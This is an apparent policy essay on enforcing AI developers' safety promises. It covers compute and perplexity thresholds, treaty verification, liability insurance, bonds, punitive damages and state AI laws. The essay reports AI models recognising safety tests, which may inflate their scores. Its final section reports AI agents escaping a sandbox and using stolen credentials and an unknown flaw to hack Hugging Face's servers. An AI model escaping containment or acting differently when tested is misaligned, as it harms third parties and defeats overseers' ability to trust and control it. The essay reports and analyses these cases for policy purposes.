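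On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. These included some that advanced the frontier, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ used alone will miss capable models, and blamed it for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more believable.

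But lowering the threshold makes inspection harder. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 7 million of the quarter's 216 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to verify 97% of the total to rule out such a run, compared with 68% for the higher threshold. If algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually they will be unable to distinguish a forbidden run from ordinary error in the accounts.

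Better algorithms matter more for some promises than for others. The example pledge is a promise of compute itself, so better algorithms do not make it harder to check. A promise to pause at 10²⁶ operations uses compute as a proxy for danger. With better algorithms, a developer could stay below that threshold and still build a model that the promise's drafters would have wanted to stop, so this kind of promise also needs a measure of capability.

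### Limits set by perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, and for the first limit these should concern whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity would be used "alongside other evaluations".

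To measure perplexity, an evaluator gives the model text it has not seen in training, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Researchers also call this the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

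The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives Pachocki's published figures, measured on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

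Developers could reach a limit there soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, compared with nearly three years at the older rate. The faster trend is based on less than a year of models, so it could easily change.

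The proposal is incomplete by the standards of a well-drafted promise. It would give developers a numerical trigger, but it does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters findings reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the published figures because they come from private code, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

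Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

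| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. His remaining objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that if a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larger pretrained models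 also misbehaved less in its automated tests, with an average score of 2.67 for Fable 5.2 against 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. But Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise such tests, which may partly explain the better scores.

Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning step by step makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, and that developers measure perplexity on different data. OpenAI also wants other evaluations, so Kaplan's table is decisive only against a limit that uses loss alone. Loss still has an advantage for a drafter because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. They would learn that a powerful model was on the way while it was still relatively easy to stop.

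Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A sensible limit would apply once any of these measures crossed its threshold. A developer would therefore gain little by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the capability score would rise instead.

Someone outside the company would still have to take the measurements. To measure perplexity, an evaluator could keep a secret collection of new text and test every developer's model on it, though the scores would need a common unit if the models divide text into tokens differently. The evaluator must also know that it has received the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the same model was used in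 training or is in public use. Neither side would see the other's secrets, but current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a powerful state.

### Two weapons treaties

Governments have previously had to choose between trusting a promise and checking compliance through inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no provision for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

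In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

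The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires states to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories and to admit international inspectors. Companies can protect trade secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. The treaty also lets a state demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but no state has done so.

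Inspectors were much less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Inspectors of AI developers would likewise find it harder to detect a secret training run than to confirm a declared one.

Inspections may not explain the contrast between the treaties. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and many armies no longer valued chemical weapons, so states may have been readier to give them up. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones, because an army needs them by the tonne, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample using ordinary equipment. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001,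 arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

Training a frontier model is closer to making chemical weapons than biological ones, since it takes large industrial sites that use a lot of power. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required, training will become more like making biological weapons. Governments that want to inspect AI development therefore have a reason to agree on access early, while there are still large sites to inspect.

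## Providing for harm that comes late or exceeds the developer's means

Even if an auditor proves a breach and a court awards damages, the victims may receive little, because the developer may have closed years earlier or the damages may exceed its assets. Both are problems of tail liability, the obligation to pay for harm that appears many years after the act or that is rare and very large.

Late harm and very large harm call for different remedies. Suppose an AI model writes faulty control software for a water utility, and the fault contaminates a town's supply fifteen years later. The damages may be well within the developer's means, so the difficulty is making sure the money is still there when the town needs it. If criminals use a model to shut down a national power grid next month, the developer will still exist but may be able to pay for only a fraction of the damage. Harm can also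 be both late and large, for example if someone uses stolen model weights in a biological attack years after the theft.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this affects how much care a company takes to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

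Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year but save the developer only $10 million. If the safeguard cost $30 million a year, its benefit to society would exceed its cost, but a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

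In general, let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the developer's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)L is smallest, which means spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. The developer instead minimises x + p(x)y, so it stops when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still prevent about L/y dollars of expected harm. Here L/y is 5, so the developer would turn down precautions that prevent almost $5 of expected harm for each dollar they cost. A manager who rounds a 0.1% chance down to zero would spend even less.

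Limited assets also encourage companies to take risks they should avoid altogether. If the model earned $60 million a year and nobody could make it safer, selling it would cost society a net $40 million a year, but the developer would still make $40 million.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose the safeguard costs $15 million and courts consider it part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, buying it still saves the developer only $10 million. Under a negligence rule, buying it frees the developer from liability entirely and saves $20 million, so the developer buys it. But the court has to know what reasonable care requires, which is difficult with a new technology.

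Delay makes these incentives much weaker. If 5% of companies fail each year, only 46% survive for 15 years. Suppose the $100 billion of harm would appear 15 years after the careless act. The developer's expected loss falls from $20 million to $9.3 million because the company may no longer exist by then. At a discount rate of 15%, that loss is worth only $1.1 million today, while society, using a rate of 3%, would value the full expected harm at about $64 million. Owners can weaken the incentives further by paying themselves the company's assets before any claims arrive.

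### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Developers would pay the premiums, probably passing some of the cost on to customers, and insurers would pay the victims. With full cover at a fair price, the developer in the example would pay $100 million a year, or $50 million with the safeguard, so it would be willing to spend $30 million on the safeguard.

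The developer has little reason to buy this insurance unless it is required to, because four fifths of the premium would pay for harm that its own assets could never cover.

Compulsory insurance can also make a developer less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If extra safety inspections would not lower its premium, the utility may skip them because the insurer bears the loss. Without insurance, the utility would have its own $200 million at stake. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need the kind of access that auditors need.

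Governments could instead admit only companies with enough assets to pay for an accident, but this would exclude some whose activities are worthwhile. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Someone willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, even without millions in assets. Shavell warns that minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance can both keep out companies with few assets. In AI, a high minimum would favour the largest developers.

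### Pooled cover for nuclear accidents

Companies in the same industry can also agree to share one another's losses. Owners of American nuclear plants have done this under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to the end of 2065. The act requires owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers offer, according to the text at OpenJurist. That is currently $500 million per site.

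If an accident causes more harm than this primary cover can pay for, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These later payments bring the total to $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise it to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry's liability is capped there, and Congress would have to approve any further compensation. In return for the cap, owners accept liability for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

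Owners pay little until an accident happens, because they pay only for the primary cover in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet used up the primary cover, so the owners' later payments remain untested. The law also limits those payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

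Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners part of the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of harm to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear over $42 billion. Supporters reply that victims might receive less money, and receive it more slowly, through ordinary lawsuits.

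An AI pool would have far fewer members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split a $15 billion bill equally, each would owe $2.5 billion. A disaster at one could also drive away the others' customers and investors just as their payments fell due. Equal shares are a further problem because a careless member pays no more than a careful one. A drafter could reduce this problem by charging the developer at fault a larger share and making outside inspection a condition of membership.

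### Funds for costs that come later

A fund suits late harm better than very large harm. The developer pays into it every year, and a trustee keeps the money out of reach of the company and its creditors. To build up a fund of F dollars over n years at an interest rate of r, the yearly payment is

F × r / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

Building a $1 billion fund over 20 years at 4% interest requires payments of about $34 million a year. These total $672 million, and interest provides the rest.

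A fund starts nearly empty, and after five years it would hold only about $182 million. If 5% of developers fail each year, only 36% would survive to make all 20 payments. A single payment of $456 million at the start would avoid this risk but tie up much more of the developer's money early on. Even when full, the fund would cover only 1% of a $100 billion disaster.

Owners of US nuclear reactors build up similar funds to pay for decommissioning, which means dismantling a closed reactor and cleaning up its site. Federal rules require owners to hold the money in a trust outside their control or provide an equivalent guarantee. Owners must also report regularly on whether the funding is enough, so regulators can demand more while the reactor is still earning money. But decommissioning is certain to happen, and engineers can estimate its cost. An AI developer would have to guess how much to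 save for harm that might never happen.

### Bonds and the oil wells

A surety bond is a contract in which one company, the surety, agrees to pay if another company does not meet an obligation. The company that buys the bond pays the surety a fee. If the buyer goes bankrupt, the surety covers the loss only up to the amount of the bond, so if that amount is set too low, the public bears the rest.

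Operators of oil and gas wells on US federal land must plug their wells and restore the site, and they provide a bond in case they fail to. *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the average bond in 2018 was only $2,122 per well, slightly less than ten years earlier. It concluded that 84% of the bonds GAO could link to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, identified another 89 wells that it would have to clean up itself.

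The minimum bond amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. They also didn't depend on the number of wells, so an operator could cover all its wells in a state with a single $25,000 bond, although cleaning up one well costs $71,000 on average. The bureau could have demanded more, but 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum, according to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

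In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum to $150,000 for the wells on one lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the new statewide minimum just covers the median clean-up cost of $497,000, but only about a tenth of the average, because some operators have many wells.

In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management proposed returning to the old bond amounts. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), it argues that large bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that it can raise individual bonds when it reviews them. It has made those reviews stricter, with set deadlines and closer attention to risky operators. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that taxpayers could face $6.2 billion in clean-up costs if bonds fell back to their 2023 average, though this assumes that no operator would pay more than its bond. The bureau estimates a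 much smaller cost to itself and the public, $1.3 million to $3 million a year, compared with savings of $7.4 million to $15.2 million for operators, as quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*.

New Mexico, by contrast, raised its minimum bond on state land to $150,000 in September 2026, the first increase in 40 years, as KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports. Industry groups dispute the state's authority to do this, so the state asked a court to confirm it.

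An AI developer's bond should be tied to something that grows with the risk, such as its compute or revenue, and not rely on officials to raise it later. Bonds work best for obligations with a known price. Under the example pledge, a developer that reserved only 1.5% of its chip-hours in the first quarter could owe up to $319 million for the missing hours. A bond of that size would protect independent safety researchers if the developer went bankrupt, but nobody could set the size of a bond for a biological attack with similar confidence.

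### Making owners or taxpayers pay

If a company has too little money to pay for the harm it causes, the law can make its owners pay. Courts normally protect shareholders from a company's debts, but legislators could make a parent company liable for harm caused by a subsidiary that develops AI. Shavell points out that this reduces risk only to the extent that the owners have money to lose and can control what the company does. A parent company usually meets both conditions. Someone with a few shares in a listed company has almost no control. Making such shareholders liable without limit might also drive wealthy investors away and leave the shares to people with little to lose.

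A government backstop can pay for far larger disasters than any company can, but taxpayers bear the cost. It also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm unless the government demands safeguards in return. The US Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors who run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can still fine them for safety violations, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking safety rules. An AI backstop would need similar conditions, so officials would have to know which safeguards to require, which is also the main difficulty with ordinary safety regulation.

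### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for some of the risk of a disaster before it happens. Weil starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. When a smaller incident shows that a developer risked such a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the harm that might have happened.

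In the example, the developer's assets leave $80 billion of the possible $100 billion in harm uncovered. Suppose near misses from the same danger have a 10% chance of happening each year, which makes them 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. A court could then award $80 billion divided by 100, or $800 million, in punitive damages after each near miss. The developer would expect to pay $80 million a year in these damages, on top of the $20 million a year it already expects to lose from the catastrophe. Its total expected loss would equal the $100 million of expected harm, so it would buy the $30 million safeguard.

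This only works if near misses happen, and Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a disaster that comes without smaller incidents first. Liability also does little about competition between developers. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that a leading developer's progress could push others to hurry, and that courts could not sensibly make the leader pay for what the others do.

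Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A filter that halved the number of small incidents would save the developer $40 million a year in expected punitive damages, even if the chance of disaster stayed the same. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts that this danger is real and proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. A court would award them only where the best way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the larger one. This helps if courts can tell when that is true, but they would have to rely on experts who disagree.

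The size of the award also depends on how much more likely near misses are than the catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. Each award would be $8 billion if the court thought near misses were 10 times as likely, but $80 million if it thought they were 1,000 times as likely. Both sides would hire experts to argue for the figure that suited them, and some people might expose themselves to a small harm in the hope of a large award. Because the damages go to today's plaintiffs, they also leave no money for the victims of a later disaster.

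Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a stopgap until governments can regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. According to Harvard College (2026), he has more recently combined punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. This combination is more convincing than punitive damages alone, because an insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer even if no near miss had happened. But for sudden disasters that exceed the available insurance, governments still have to rely mainly on regulation.

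### What insurers offered in late 2026

Developers could not buy anything close to full insurance cover in late 2026. Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, offered a policy for errors by AI models that paid at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British insurer of AI risks, said the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

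| Source of money | Largest payment | Share of a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | $50 million | 0.05% |
| Fund after 20 years of payments | $1 billion | 1% |
| A pool as large as the nuclear one | $16.3 billion | 16% |
| All the assets of the developer in the example | $20 billion | 20% |

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). A developer that cannot get enough insurance has to pay many claims itself. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to do so. Such self-insurance protects victims only if the money sits in a separate trust, because money in the developer's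 own accounts would be lost if the company failed.

Insurers were also preparing to withdraw cover from businesses that use AI. Most existing policies do not mention AI, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, Hindustan Times reports. Since January 2026, new standard clauses have let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes one that excludes bodily injury, property damage and harm such as defamation. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

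Insurers have withdrawn less cover so far than these filings suggest. Bloomberg Law describes use of the exclusions as limited, and AIG told regulators that it had no plans to apply its own immediately, according to *The coverage gap*. However, National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. If they do, businesses that suffer losses will have more reason to seek compensation from the developer, whose own cover is small.

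David Sacks, the White House adviser, thinks insurance could help enforce the White House accord. He suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover claims against the company's directors. That might push directors to fix the problem, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

### Bills that would widen or limit liability

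Lawmakers disagree about whether developers should face more liability or less. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes SB 3444, an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI that would protect frontier developers from liability if an AI model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer would lose this protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published a safety plan.

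OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis quotes Anat Lior, a law professor, as saying that courts do not usually consider a company's state of mind when it engages in highly dangerous activities. In April, experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

SB 3444 would make the judgment-proof problem worse. A developer that caused $900 million of property damage could have to pay for all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion might pay nothing. The nuclear scheme also limits liability, but it first guarantees victims billions of dollars, whereas the bill would not require developers to guarantee any money.

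Illinois did pass a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly outside audits, but it does not give citizens a right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). A penalty of that size would hardly matter to a developer with $20 billion, so the audits are more useful than the penalties.

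Several proposals in Congress would widen liability. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan presented the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because the victims of a large accident may never have used the model or agreed to its terms. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without any such federal law.

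Senators have also discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking such steps. The same draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate House proposal would suspend, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, but leave general consumer protection laws in force (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Drafters therefore cannot assume that a state rule will still apply when a long-term commitment has to be met.

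### Pricing a risk without a record of losses

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes, but there are reasons to think they can manage without one. The nuclear industry obtained liability insurance decades before Three Mile Island. Insurers of AI models often run simulated tests to estimate how likely errors are, Hindustan Times reports, and this gives outsiders a rough check on the technology. Insurers can also start with small policies and adjust their prices each year as they learn. Cyber insurance developed in much the same way. General policies first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then excluded them, and insurers later sold separate cyber policies.

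A premium can also be useful without being exactly right. If the insurer in the example charged twice the fair premium but halved it for a developer with the safeguard, the developer would have more than enough reason to buy the safeguard. But the discount has to reflect real differences in safety, which an inspector may be able to judge without knowing the overall level of risk.

The case against insurance is much stronger for very large losses. Suppose six developers have each sold advanced models for four years without a catastrophe. Those 24 developer-years are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk as high as 12% per developer. Insurers would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below 0.1%. For a $100 billion loss, the fair premium would be $100 million a year if the risk were 0.1% and $12 billion if it were 12%. Simulated tests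 cannot make up for the short record, because models may behave differently in tests and because the developer may replace the insured model with a more capable one during the policy.

Insurers also rely on most customers not having accidents in the same year, but a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Even an insurer that knew the exact risk would need capital to pay such claims. If it had to hold the full $100 billion, and investors wanted an extra 3% a year for the risk, the capital alone would cost $3 billion a year, thirty times the expected harm.

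The history of nuclear insurance supports this caution. Private insurers offered $140 million of cover at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. They now offer $500 million, which is less after inflation. After more than four decades of experience, they still do not cover the worst accidents. Reactor owners obtained larger cover only by promising to pay for one another's losses after an accident.

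Pooling avoids the pricing problem, since members can promise to share the cost of a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. A government could require AI developers to buy as much insurance as the market offers and to join a pool for losses above that. Insurers would then inspect developers for the risks that can be priced. For the rest, the government would have to set the amount each developer owes, which should be low enough for the developer to pay and high enough for its managers to care.

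## Making the promise enforceable in law

Insurance and damages help people after an AI model has harmed them, but a developer can break a promise long before anyone is hurt. If the developer in the example pledge gave half of its reserved chips to a product team, there would be no victim to sue it. A public announcement is not normally a contract, because the public gives the company nothing in return. The promise has legal force only if a law lets a person or an official go to court over the breach itself, or over a false statement about it.

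### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) does this for safety frameworks. Since 1 January 2026, it has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except those that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

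Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general must prove that the company did not follow its own text, but not that anyone was harmed. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

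The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with high hacking ability, or only for one that could also work alone for long periods. A court would struggle to find a breach if the text allowed both readings. When California sued OpenAI nine months later, it relied on older laws.

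New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text allowed a penalty of up to $10 million, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows, but legislators replaced it in 2026 with a version much closer to California's. The new maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

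The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to fall in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and adopting and following a framework with the contents it specifies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must satisfy the act in some other way. The European Commission can fine a company, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

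| Law | Start date | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 for the ban on false statements, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Attorney general | $3 million per violation |
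| EU AI Act | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The dates for Illinois come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

All four laws suit conditional promises best, because a framework must contain thresholds and safeguards. A state could enforce a resource promise such as the example pledge only if the developer chose to write it into its framework. The state laws also work mainly after something has gone wrong. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 gives officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

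### Whether developers respond by promising less

A developer decides most of what it promises in its framework, so it can avoid a breach by promising less. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but sets no minimum for how cautious those thresholds must be. A promise only to "consider" stronger safeguards, for example, would be very hard to violate.

This was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, and lets officials check their claims. The resulting evidence is meant to inform later laws. One choice California faces in implementing the act is how detailed the frameworks should be.

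Anthropic wrote a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53, which is some evidence that developers limit what a state can enforce. After the law took effect, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and a $1 million fine is too small to explain the change.

Larger fines would make the problem worse. Suppose a developer fully intends to reserve 10% of its compute but sees a 5% chance of falling short by accident. It would report a shortfall honestly, so it expects to be fined if one happens. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $50,000, while a $2.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $125 million. Under the larger fine, the developer would do better to promise 8% and aim for 10%.

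Legislators can reduce this effect by punishing concealment much more heavily than a shortfall that the company reports itself. They can also set a minimum, as the EU does by imposing duties that apply whatever a company promises. Consumer law also helps because it covers a company's claims in blog posts and advertisements as well as in its framework, so a cautious framework does not protect a company that makes bolder claims elsewhere.

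### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important test of that idea concerns the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. They had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

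California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. On 16 November he sued both OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business, in San Francisco Superior Court. The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

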